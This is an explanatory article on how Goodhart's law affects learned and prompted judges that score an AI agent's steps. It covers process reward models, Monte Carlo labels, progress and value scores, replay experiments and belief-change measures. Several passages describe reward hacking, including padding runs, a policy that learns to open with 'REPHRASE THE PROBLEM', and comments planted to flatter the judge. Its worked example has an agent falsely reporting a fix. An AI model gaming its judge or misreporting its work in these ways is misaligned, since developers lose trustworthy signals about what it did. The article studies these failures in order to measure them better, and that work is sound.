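# Goodhart's law in scoring an agent's steps with a learned or prompted judge

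## Judges, step scores and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. The law comes from economics, but it applies wherever someone optimises a stand-in because the real goal is hard to measure. This happens in the development of AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly acting (running a command, searching the web, editing a file) and reading the result. Developers usually cannot check directly how good each action was, so they have a second model, the judge, score the actions. They use the scores to compare agents, pick the best of several attempts, or train the agent further.

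### An agent run and its steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the function `mean_price`, which crashes when the shopping cart is empty, so that it returns `None` instead. The agent might proceed as follows.

1. It runs the test suite. One test fails, with a division by zero.
2. It opens the file and finds that the function divides the sum of the prices by their number.
3. It adds a line that returns 0 for an empty cart.
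4. It runs the tests again. All pass, because the test for the empty cart checks only that the function does not crash.
5. It reports that it has fixed the bug.

The whole sequence, including the agent's reasoning and everything it observed, is an agent run, or trajectory. Each numbered item is a step, which here is an action with its observation but in other settings may be a single line of reasoning. The model that produces the steps is the policy. The developer also has a test that the agent never sees, which checks for `None`, and the run fails it. This test serves as ground truth, a check of the goal that does not depend on any judge.

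An outcome score for this run is therefore 0, which is correct but not very useful. It penalizes steps 1 and 2, which were good work, as much as step 3, which spoiled the run. Working out which steps earned the result is the credit-assignment problem. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper on judging mathematical solutions, that this problem gets worse as the mathematics gets harder. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one failed provides little information. A step score shows where the error is, which is also what anyone debugging an agent wants to know.

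Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench*, a collection of agent runs with expert labels on every step, that a solver of mathematical problems can backtrack from a wrong line, whereas an agent that has sent the wrong email or deleted a file often cannot undo it. An outcome score comes too late to prevent such mistakes. A failed run can also look successful if only its end is checked. In the example, someone who reads only the request and the final reply sees a bug report and a polite claim to have fixed the bug. *trajectory-judge* (2026) concerns faults of this sort, which a judge can find only by checking the steps.

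### Learned judges and prompted judges

The literature mostly calls a learned judge a process reward model, or PRM. Developers train it on steps that already carry labels. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and then fine-tuned a language model to predict the mark at the end of each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the general form. For a task x and the steps s₁ to sₜ taken so far, the judge computes

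rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where f is the network and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a label y of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training lowers the loss −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). A judge that gives 0.9 to a bad step incurs a loss of 2.3; had it given 0.1, the loss would have been 0.1.

Human labels are expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual substitutes, which are labels from a stronger model and Monte Carlo estimates. To make a Monte Carlo estimate for a step, the developer has the policy finish the run many times from that step and counts the successes. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses these estimates in a coding task. The first step of a run counts as positive if its estimate is at least 0.5. For later steps, the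 main requirement is that the estimate not fall too far below the previous step's.

For the shopping-cart run, a learned judge might take the task description and steps 1 to 3 as input and output a score of 0.15. Its scores for the whole run might be 0.98, 0.96, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.40 (these figures are invented). Depending on the judge, a score stands for either the chance that the step is correct or the chance that the run will still succeed.

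A prompted judge needs no training. The developer gives a general language model written instructions, often a rubric (a list of criteria). *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) describes this as the flexible option where no PRM exists for the task, especially in open-ended work where progress is hard to specify. Fan and colleagues print a full set of instructions. The model must act as a strict but fair annotator and give +1 to a correct step that moves the task forward, 0 to a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a web page that fails to load, and −1 to a wrong or harmful step. It must judge each step by what the agent could have known at the time. After a −1, later steps that build on the mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it.

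The input is a structured record: the question, the tools on offer, the numbered messages of the run, and a list of the messages to label. For the shopping-cart run, a good judge would first reason through the steps and then end its output like this:

```
{"step_labels": {"1": 1, "2": 1, "3": -1, "4": -1, "5": -1},
 "final_label": -1,
 "explanations": {"3": "Returns 0; the task asked for None."}}
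```

Step 4 gets −1 although rerunning the tests is sensible in itself, because it builds on the wrong edit.

Developers also differ in how much they let a prompted judge see. Fan and colleagues give the judge the complete run and instruct it to ignore hindsight. *Counsel* (2026) prevents hindsight by showing the judge one model call at a time, with only the information the agent had at that moment. *AJ-Bench* (2026) asks its judge for a single true-or-false verdict on the whole run, which makes it an outcome judge even though its input includes the steps. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reserves its title for judges that carry out explicit checks, for instance by gathering evidence, and use the results. Such a judge could call `mean_price` on an empty cart and see that it returns 0.

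### Three uses of a step score

The same score can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the developer does with it.

The mildest use of a judge is to report its average score over a few hundred runs. The judge's errors make the reported number wrong, but they don't change any run. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that the direction of the error matters even here, because a false fail causes a retry while a false pass certifies a broken agent. Reported scores also tend to end up guiding decisions, as when a developer tries twenty prompts and ships the one with the best average.

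Choosing among candidates by score puts optimization pressure on the score. In best-of-N, the policy produces N candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Search does the same within a run. For example, the coding system in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* extends several partial paths at once and keeps the three that its judge scores highest. The pressure grows with N, because the top-scoring candidate out of a thousand is more likely to be one the judge scored far too high than the top-scoring candidate out of two. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, though, so it can only find what the policy already produces.

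Training removes that limit. When the developer uses the score as a reward, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring steps more common in the next batch of runs, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. A high-scoring quirk that turned up once in ten thousand runs can become a habit. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* takes a gentler approach, using step scores during training only to decide where to sample further and basing the reward on the outcome.

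### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither sentence gives a mechanism, but Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They call the goal G and the measure M, and imagine a regulator who cannot act on G and so admits only states in which M exceeds some threshold, where a higher threshold means more pressure.

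In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. If the policy proposes two hundred versions of step 3, the top-scoring edit is probably good, but the judge probably also overrates it. Every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this variant as the easiest to deal with, since someone who knows the size of the noise can discount for it. The problem would be more serious with a judge that is usually close but very occasionally far off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect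 for normal errors, but if the errors follow a power law with thicker tails than the goal, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top values.

In the extremal variant, a relation that held over the ordinary range fails beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, the learned relation may be too simple. If the patches in the training data added between zero and five tests, and those with more tests were better, a judge may extrapolate and give its highest score to a step that adds four hundred trivial ones. Second, the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. This also happens when an edit is longer than the judge's input limit, because the score then covers only the part that fits. According to *Embedded Agency*, the extremal variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional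 one because the break comes suddenly.

In the causal variant, the developer intervenes to raise the measure in a way that bypasses the reason it was correlated with the goal. For example, agents that reran the tests in old runs may have succeeded more often because careful agents both rerun tests and fix bugs. A judge trained on those runs scores rerunning highly, and a policy trained on that score will rerun the tests after every edit without fixing any more bugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example in which informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model may use length as a sign of quality. The paper counts the effect as causal even when someone only selects the longer answers. For Manheim and Garrabrant, the causal variant requires an intervention, and selection alone produces only the regressional and extremal variants. Their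 distinction is more useful here because it separates best-of-N selection from training.

The adversarial variant involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training a policy on a judge's score creates a similar incentive. The policy in the example might learn to put a comment above its edit in step 3 stating that the return value matches the specification, which may raise the score considerably without improving the function. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies, but warned that stronger models might be capable of them.

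The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" hardly seems to be what Goodhart was talking about. The first objection has some force for step scores. A flattering comment could first appear by accident and spread because it raises scores, and the finished runs would look the same as if the policy had planned to deceive. The variants also often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say.

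### Why steps are more exposed than outcomes

A judge of outcomes can fail in all of these ways too, but scoring steps gives a judge more chances to err, because a run of forty steps has forty step scores and only one outcome score. If a judge errs on one item in twenty, and the errors are independent, about 87% of such runs contain at least one wrong step score, while 5% have a wrong outcome score. In training, each error in the policy's favour rewards a step that didn't deserve it. Real runs can be much longer. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the judge has to decide for each of hundreds of steps which of tens of subgoals it targets, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it.

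The rule for combining the step scores introduces its own distortions. The table compares the run with the five invented scores above to the same run with five harmless extra steps, such as reopening the file, that score 0.98 each.

| Rule | Original run | With five harmless steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.39 | 8.29 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.051 | 0.046 |

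The run is equally broken in both columns. Padding raises the score under the sum and the mean, but not under the minimum, which depends only on the worst step. Lightman and colleagues chose the product because it represents the probability that every step is correct, and they acknowledge that it slightly penalises length. They also had to decide whether a neutral step counts as good or bad, a question that does not come up for a final answer.

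Ground truth for a single step is rare. A hidden test can check the outcome of a coding task automatically, but Lightman and colleagues knew of no simple way to automate step labelling, even in mathematics, and trained on about 800,000 human labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) says that for agents, the usual automatic substitute, finishing the run many times from each step, is unreliable and becomes infeasible on long, complex tasks.

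Experts do not fully agree either. Fan and colleagues had two experts label each run, with official solutions and three models' labels to consult, and the two agreed on 89.1% of steps. Agreement can be far lower on reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026), on systems that search documents to answer questions, reports a frontier model's audit of its model-made labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the labels and the audit was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Part of the problem is that a "correct" step is not clearly defined. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) found no formal definition in the earlier literature, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the position of the first error because "correct" becomes ambiguous after it.

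A developer who suspects a step judge may therefore have nothing to check it against. Zheng and colleagues rate outcome reward models as the hardest to exploit because they rely on verified results. An outcome judge lacks that protection on a task with no hidden test, where its score is also a guess, made once per run rather than once per step.

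## Deciding what a step score should measure

Before building a judge, a developer has to decide what its scores should measure. Zheng and colleagues write that a learned judge predicts the correctness, plausibility or progress of each step, and they give a single formula for all three. A developer can use the same network and loss for any of these quantities and change only the labels. Two judges trained on different labels can therefore give the same step opposite scores, even if each is right about the quantity it was trained to predict.

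### Five things a score can mean

Let hₜ be everything in the run up to and including step t, aₜ the action at step t, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the run passes the ground-truth check and 0 if it fails.

Local correctness, cₜ, is 1 if the step's claims are true and its action makes sense given hₜ₋₁, and 0 otherwise. Later events cannot change it. Several benchmarks for mathematical judges test only whether the judge can find the first incorrect step, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. Another benchmark, PRMBench, groups the errors in a step under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, so "correct" can mean more than containing no false statements.

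Value is the probability of success from this point on:

vₜ = P(Y = 1 | hₜ).

The chance of success after a step depends on which policy continues the run, since a strong policy may succeed from a position where a weak one always fails. This chance also differs from belief movement, which is how far a step shifts a model's probabilities over the possible answers.

Progress is the change in value that a step brings:

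Δₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁.

Some researchers use "progress" to mean the share of a task already done, as in ProgRM, a system that Zheng and colleagues list. That share differs from the chance that the agent will finish the task, because an agent can complete nine tenths of a task in a way that makes the last tenth impossible.

The causal effect of replacing one action compares what the agent did with something else it could have done at the same point. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define it as

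θₜ(a, a′) = E[Y with a′ at step t − Y with a at step t | hₜ₋₁],

where a is the actual action and a′ the alternative. A positive number means that the alternative would have been better. The effect has no value until someone names the alternative.

Relevance to the task has no standard formula. For a file-finding task, He and colleagues check whether a step opens or reveals a file that the reference solution changes. They conclude that judges reading a whole run pick out something closer to relevance than to causal effect. A step's relevance and its causal effect can differ. A text search that returns nothing adds no content for later steps to use, yet it may lead the agent to abandon the right directory. Reading a long file in full may change none of the agent's later actions.

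### A five-step run

These quantities can differ widely. In a constructed example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that adds up a month's sales but leaves out the last day. The agent has ten minutes, and half of its attempts from the starting state succeed, so v₀ is 0.5.

| Step | What the agent does | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the function on a sample month and sees that the sales of the 31st are missing | Yes | 0.6 | +0.1 |
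| 2 | Remarks that the file dates from March, when it dates from May | No | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Spends four minutes on an accurate summary of time-zone rules, which have nothing to do with the bug | Yes | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | Edits the wrong function, which causes a crash whose error message leads to the faulty line | No | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 5 | Undoes that edit and corrects the faulty line | Yes | 1.0 | +0.3 |

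Scoring by correctness ranks steps 1, 3 and 5 above steps 2 and 4. Scoring by progress ranks the mistaken edit level with the repair, and puts the accurate summary of time zones last, below the false remark about March. Neither ranking contains an error, since the false remark did no harm and the accurate summary used up time that the agent needed.

The progress scores add up to 0.5, which is the final value of 1.0 minus the initial 0.5. The sum always equals the final value minus the initial value, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

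The causal effect of step 4 depends on which action it is compared with. Suppose that opening the faulty function at that point would have raised the chance of success to 0.8, and that reading more about time zones would have lowered it to 0.2. The wrong edit, at 0.7, was then 0.1 worse than opening the right function and 0.5 better than reading more. Progress compares the edit with the average chance of success over the actions this agent tends to take next, which is the 0.4 in the table. As He and colleagues point out, progress therefore shows how a step compares with the agent's own habits and not with the best available action.

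### Monte Carlo labels measure value

In practice, the choice of labels often determines what a step score measures before the developer has thought about it. Monte Carlo labels take less human work when the result can be checked, because nobody has to read the steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) popularized the method for mathematics in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, finished each partial solution eight times. A step's soft label is the share of these completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise. They trained their judge on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions, then used its step scores as the reward for a small model, Mistral-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when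 the reward came from an outcome judge.

The definition suits that purpose, but it is a definition of value. In the five-step run, about three of eight completions would succeed after the digression in step 3, giving a soft label of 0.375. The hard label would almost certainly be 1, because the chance that all eight completions fail is only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Every other step would almost certainly get a hard label of 1 too, even though two of the steps in the run are incorrect.

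They can also mark a good step as bad. If a problem is so hard that the completer solves it once in twenty tries even after a flawless first step, all eight completions fail about two times in three, and the step gets a 0. A stronger completer would change that label even though the step is the same.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this confusion in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took 860,000 solutions and labelled the steps twice, once by Monte Carlo with eight completions and once by asking a large language model whether each step was correct. They trained a judge on each set of labels, and another on about 264,000 samples from the human-labelled data of Lightman and colleagues. They then tested the judges on ProcessBench and Best-of-8. In ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution, and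 its F1 score is high only if it both finds errors and accepts correct solutions. Best-of-8 measures how often the solution the judge scores highest among eight has the right answer.

| Source of the labels | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the columns. The accuracy column deserves little weight, since its scores are within a point of each other and a plain majority vote over the eight answers beat them all, at 66.2%. The differences in finding errors are much larger. The human labels are for different solutions, so the fair comparison is between the Monte Carlo and language-model labels, which cover the same data. Monte Carlo labels beat even the human labels on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell behind on harder problems.

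A more direct test uses solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, as the five-step run does. Zhang and colleagues had people check correct-answer solutions by hand and found that such cases became more common as the problems got harder. ProcessBench contains 521 of them. A judge trained on Math-Shepherd's labels identified the wrong step in 3.8% of these cases on average, while the same base model trained on human labels did so in 38.2%. This gap would be expected if the first judge had learned value. Its labels come from a policy that often reaches the right answer despite the mistake, so they provide little evidence that the step is wrong.

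Two further results fit the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter rules for the Monte Carlo label, up to requiring all eight completions to succeed, and the judge did worse on both tests as the rules got stricter. Strict rules label many correct steps on hard problems as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo and the language model agreed on where the error was, which removed about 60% of the data. The judge trained on the rest found errors about as well as the one trained on all of the language model's labels.

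### The case for scoring progress

Zhang and colleagues regard it as a defect when a correctness score also reflects value. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the premise that step scores should mainly measure correctness. They want a policy that reaches right answers more often, and they argue that it may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach them. On this view, the wrong edit in step 4 should keep its credit.

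They also argue against scoring value itself, because value mixes the merit of a step with the merit of the position it started from. Suppose a search compares two partial solutions. The latest step lowered the first solution's value from 0.80 to 0.75 and raised the second's from 0.30 to 0.50. Because real searches keep only a few candidates, one that ranks by value keeps the solution that just got worse and may drop the one that just improved.

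Value does more damage when it is used as a training reward. A step that changes nothing still gets a positive score if the agent is already in a good position, so padding raises the total, as it did for the shopping-cart run when step scores were summed. Setlur and colleagues observed this failure when they added a strong model's value to the reward. The policy learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never learned the better strategy of solving it. In one of their examples, it then gives the number of four-person committees that can be chosen from 25 people as 104,005, when the answer is 12,650. Rephrasing doesn't change the chance of success, so it would earn nothing if the reward measured progress.

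Progress raises a question of its own, which is whose continuations should define the value. The policy in training is the obvious candidate, but Setlur and colleagues show that its own progress adds no information. A standard training algorithm already works out, from outcomes alone, how much better each action did than the policy's average, and adding the same quantity again gives the same update. They therefore measure progress under a different policy, which they call the prover, and add it to the outcome reward:

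reward for step t = Q + αA,

where Q is the value of the step under the policy in training, A is the step's progress under the prover, and α sets the weight.

The choice of prover greatly changes the scores. A prover that can solve the problem from anywhere gives every step a progress score of zero, as does one that always fails. One way to build a prover between these extremes is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any attempt works, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If a good step on a hard problem raises the policy's own chance of success from 0.02 to 0.05, the progress is 0.03 for the policy itself, 0.11 for a prover with four attempts and 0.33 for one with 32. With a thousand attempts, the prover nearly always succeeds both before and after the step, so the progress falls to nearly zero.

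In experiments on MATH with Google's Gemma 2 models, Setlur and colleagues found that four attempts worked better than two or 32 for the smallest model. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from itself. According to their theory, this can happen because a useful prover has to separate the policy's possible actions more sharply than the policy does, without ranking them in a very different order, and a weaker model can sometimes do this. Training with progress raised accuracy more than 6 percentage points above training with an outcome judge and needed about a sixth of the samples.

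These are strong results for small models on problems with a known answer. They show that progress under a well-chosen prover is a good training signal, but the researchers chose the prover by what improved the policy, so the score is not a neutral measure of how good a step was. In practice, a learned judge also has to predict the progress, and its errors shift credit between steps. If a step leads the judge to overrate the position, that step's score is too high, and a later step's score is too low when the judge corrects its estimate.

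### Replaying a run to find the step that mattered

Explaining one particular run requires measuring how the agent's step changed that run's chance of success, so the prover can't be chosen for convenience. The direct way to measure this is to return to that point in the run and let the same agent continue many times.

He and colleagues did this with a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on real bug reports. The agent only had to name the files that a fix would change, not fix the bugs. The outcome of each replay was the share of the right files that the agent named. For 38 tasks, the researchers chose five evenly spaced points in the run. At each of these 190 points, they cut the log, reset the code to its original state and resumed the agent eight times. Including some additional replays, they ran 1,901 in total, which took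 12.7 hours.

The method can support causal claims because the history up to the cut is identical in every replay. Only random sampling decides what the agent does next, much as a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a clinical trial. For such claims to hold, the log must contain everything the agent had in view, the sampling noise must be independent of the task, and the environment must respond the same way each time. To check what they could, He and colleagues re-executed 100 actions three times each and got identical output every time. The software also never shortened the agent's context during a run.

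It also requires that the agent sometimes act differently when replayed from the same point. At five of the ten points that He and colleagues probed, the agent took the same kind of action in every replay, which left nothing to compare. In those cases they inserted a different action by hand, executed it and let the agent continue from the result. This measures a departure from the agent's normal behaviour, and the formulas as written also reverse the sign: a positive number means that the step helped if it comes from ordinary replays, but that the alternative was better if it comes from an inserted action.

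Their additivity theorem states, for a run of T steps,

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T = Y − v₀.

The progress scores add up to exactly the difference between how the run ended and how it was expected to end, which in the five-step run is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. This total follows from arithmetic, but the assumptions matter for interpreting the scores causally. Under them, each Δₜ splits into the effect of the action, compared with the agent's usual behaviour at that point, and the effect of what the tool returned. A sensible web search that brings up a misleading page would score well on the action and badly on the observation, and the remedy would be a better search tool, not a better plan. The split is informative only if the same action can return different things, because the observation part is zero by definition when the history and the action fully determine the output.

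The theorem, however, applies to exact values, and the experiment could only use estimates. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% reached the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correction for the 190 tests.

The steps may still have mattered, because with eight replays per point the experiment could detect only large effects. The replayed outcomes had an average variance of 0.034, so the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of about 0.09. If only one step had mattered, its estimated effect would have needed to be about 0.3 to survive the correction, which is as large as the effects of the biggest steps in the constructed run. At about half of the points, all eight replays ended with the same result. The points were also several steps apart, so the effects of a good step and a bad one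 between them could cancel out in the estimate.

How much a single step affects the outcome also depends on the task. An agent that opens the wrong file while searching can close it and look elsewhere, and this agent named every right file in 94% of the 499 runs. Many of its steps may really have had almost no effect. An agent that edits code, sends messages or deletes data has more ways to ruin a run in a single step, and He and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to such work.

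They argue that more replays would probably not solve the problem, because the spread of outcomes depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on the step's position or the type of tool. This is weaker evidence than the null result, because a step can raise or lower the average outcome without changing how widely outcomes vary around it. The study does establish that eight replays per point, which took many hours, did not identify a single decisive step in this setting. This is a reason to doubt individual Monte Carlo labels as findings about individual steps, since Math-Shepherd and Zhang and colleagues also used eight completions. A judge that learns from hundreds of thousands of labels can average out much of the random error, but it cannot average out the difference between value and correctness.

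### Choosing for debugging, selection and training

For debugging, correctness is the best starting point. A correctness score flags the wrong date and the wrong edit, which did no harm this time but could in another run, and it needs no replays. It misses the digression, which a progress score catches, so it helps to have both. Zheng and colleagues mention a judge, BiRM, that estimates both the correctness of past steps and the chance of future success. If the question is whether one suspicious step made the run fail, the score should measure that step's causal effect, and the replays should go to that step and one named alternative. With a pass-or-fail outcome, confirming a difference as large as that between 0.4 and 0.7 takes around 40 continuations for each of the two steps.

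If only a successful result matters, the developer should select on value. Value and progress rank candidate next steps from the same position identically, because the starting value is the same for all of them. To compare complete runs, the developer should use the last value rather than combine the values of all the steps. Multiplying them would give the successful five-step run a score of 0.10, although its final value is 1.0. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked clearly better for judges trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for judges trained on correctness. If people will rely on the reasoning as well as the answer, as with a proof or an audit, the developer should select on correctness, because value does not distinguish a sound run from a lucky one.

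For training, the evidence favours adding a progress score to an outcome reward. A reward for correctness alone would give full marks to the summary of time zones, and a policy could earn more by adding more true but useless remarks. A progress score rewards the lucky edit, but training averages over many runs, so editing the wrong function will lose more credit than it gains if it usually leads nowhere. Averaging does not protect against a bad step that reliably passes the check. A progress score has the same gaps as the outcome check it is based on, so an agent that deletes an unrelated customer table on its way to passing the hidden test loses no reward for it. The developer then has to extend the check to cover such damage or penalise the step directly with a correctness score.

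## Why a change in belief is not a measure of correctness

Replaying a run many times is slow, and it works only where someone can check the outcome. A faster way to score a step is to compare a model's beliefs just before and just after it, but this doesn't show whether the change in belief was correct. Suppose an agent thinks that a bug has one of three causes, and a step makes it rate those causes differently. The agent may have learned something, or it may have made a mistake.

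### Three ways to measure the change

Let q₀(y) be the probability that a model gives to answer y before a step, and q₁(y) the probability it gives afterwards.

Movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new beliefs and the old:

KL(q₁‖q₀) = Σ q₁(y) log [q₁(y) / q₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same and positive if they change, whichever answer gains. With logarithms to base 2, as here, the unit is the bit.

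Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its belief:

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y).

A model's entropy is zero when it puts all its probability on one answer and 1.58 bits when it divides it equally among three. The fall in entropy, H(q₀) − H(q₁), is positive when the step makes the model more certain, even of a false answer.

Truth-anchored gain measures only the change in the probability of the right answer, y\*. Its simplest form is q₁(y\*) − q₀(y\*). The logarithmic form, log q₁(y\*) − log q₀(y\*), is the gain in log score. It is +1 bit when the probability of the right answer doubles and −1 bit when it halves. A developer can compute movement and the fall in entropy without knowing the right answer, but must know it to compute truth-anchored gain.

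In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) define both the fall in entropy and the logarithmic gain for agents that search for documents. Their theory is about entropy, but they concede that a fall in entropy can reward a model for becoming "confidently wrong", so they use the gain on the known answer in training.

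### A debugging case

In a constructed example, a web service starts returning errors, and an agent considers three possible causes: (A) an expired database password, (B) a memory shortage, and (C) a faulty network rule. The true cause is A. The agent takes three steps.

1. It opens a log from the wrong machine and concludes that the service ran out of memory.
2. It restarts the service on a machine with ten times the memory. The errors continue, which counts heavily against B.
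3. It repeats that test to be sure and gets the same result.

| Step | Belief in A, B, C afterwards | Movement (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) | Gain on A (probability) | Gain on A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | | | | |
| 1. Misreads the log | 0.15, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.37 | +0.47 | −0.25 | −1.42 |
| 2. Tests the memory | 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 | 1.37 | −0.28 | +0.40 | +1.87 |
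| 3. Repeats the test | 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The movement in step 1, for instance, is 0.15 log(0.15/0.40) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.40) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.20), or −0.21 + 0.68 − 0.10.

Scoring by the fall in entropy ranks the two important steps in the wrong order. The misreading earns the highest score in the run because it made the agent fairly sure of something false, and the sound test loses points because it removed that certainty.

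Movement rewards both steps. The sound test scores higher, but largely because the agent had a mistake to undo. An agent that went straight from the starting beliefs to the final ones would have scored 0.34 bits, whereas this one scored 1.74 by taking a detour through B. An agent can therefore increase its total movement without limit by changing its mind back and forth. The other two measures don't have this problem, because their step scores add up to the difference between the start and the end. Over the whole run, the gain on A is 0.15 with or without the detour.

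Only truth-anchored gain gives the misreading a negative score and the memory test a positive one. It still doesn't measure correctness, as step 3 shows. Repeating a surprising test is good practice, but it scores zero because the agent already believed the result. The gain can also have the wrong sign. If the larger machine had happened to hold a fresh copy of the password, the errors would have stopped, and a sensible test would have moved the agent towards B. If the agent had misread the log in a way that pointed to the password, the mistake would have received a positive score.

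Like progress, truth-anchored gain credits a lucky mistake. The two can still differ, for example when an agent is sure that the password has expired but has no permission to renew it.

### Whose belief, and how to read it

The table shows the beliefs of the agent (the policy). A second model that noticed the log came from the wrong machine would barely have changed its belief in step 1. The same step can therefore get very different scores depending on which model's beliefs the developer measures.

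A change in the policy's own beliefs shows how a step affected the agent, so it is the natural measure for explaining what the agent did next. It is awkward to use during training because training changes the policy, and an identical step may earn a different score a week later. A frozen model, which the developer no longer updates, gives stable scores, but they depend heavily on the model's own knowledge. If it already assigns the correct answer a high probability, no step can raise that probability much. If it can't interpret the technical details, a decisive test may not change its beliefs. The score measures how much a step changed the judge's beliefs, and both good evidence and confident wording can change them.

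The developer also has to turn a belief into numbers. A language model computes a probability for every word it might write next, so one method is to present the causes as options A, B and C and read the probability of each letter. This requires access to those probabilities and a complete list of answers. For open questions, Hu and colleagues have the policy write several answers, use another model to group those that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one, and add up the probabilities within each group. They do this once with the retrieved document and once with a version of the question stripped of facts. The score therefore measures how much the document adds to the bare question, which can be more than it adds to what the agent had already found.

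The alternative is to prompt the model to state its confidence. This works with any model and any question, but the stated number is only generated text and may not match the confidence implied by the model's behavior.

### When movement does track the truth

Movement is attractive because it needs no answer key, and under one condition it does measure what a developer wants. Let p be the right posterior, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing everything in the run so far, including the latest step. If those are the true odds, the expected gain in log score is

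Σ p(y) [log q₁(y) − log q₀(y)].

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) turns this into

KL(p‖q₀) − KL(p‖q₁).

The expected gain is thus the belief's distance from the right posterior before the step minus its distance after the step. If the model has updated perfectly, then q₁ = p, the second distance is zero, and the expected gain equals the movement, KL(q₁‖q₀), however wrong the starting belief was.

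The memory test can serve as a check. The gain is +1.87 bits if the cause is A, −2.91 if it is B and +1.81 if it is C. If (0.55, 0.10, 0.35) are the right probabilities after step 2, the average gain weighted by them is 1.37 bits, which equals the movement in the table.

The condition fails in step 1 because a log from the wrong machine has no bearing on the bug. The right posterior was still (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). The expected gain from the agent's update was −0.40 bits, but the movement was +0.37.

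This can happen even when a model moves in the right direction. Suppose it starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, the evidence justifies 60%, and it jumps to 90%. The movement is 0.53 bits, but the expected gain is −0.42 bits, so the model would have done better to ignore the evidence and stay at 50%.

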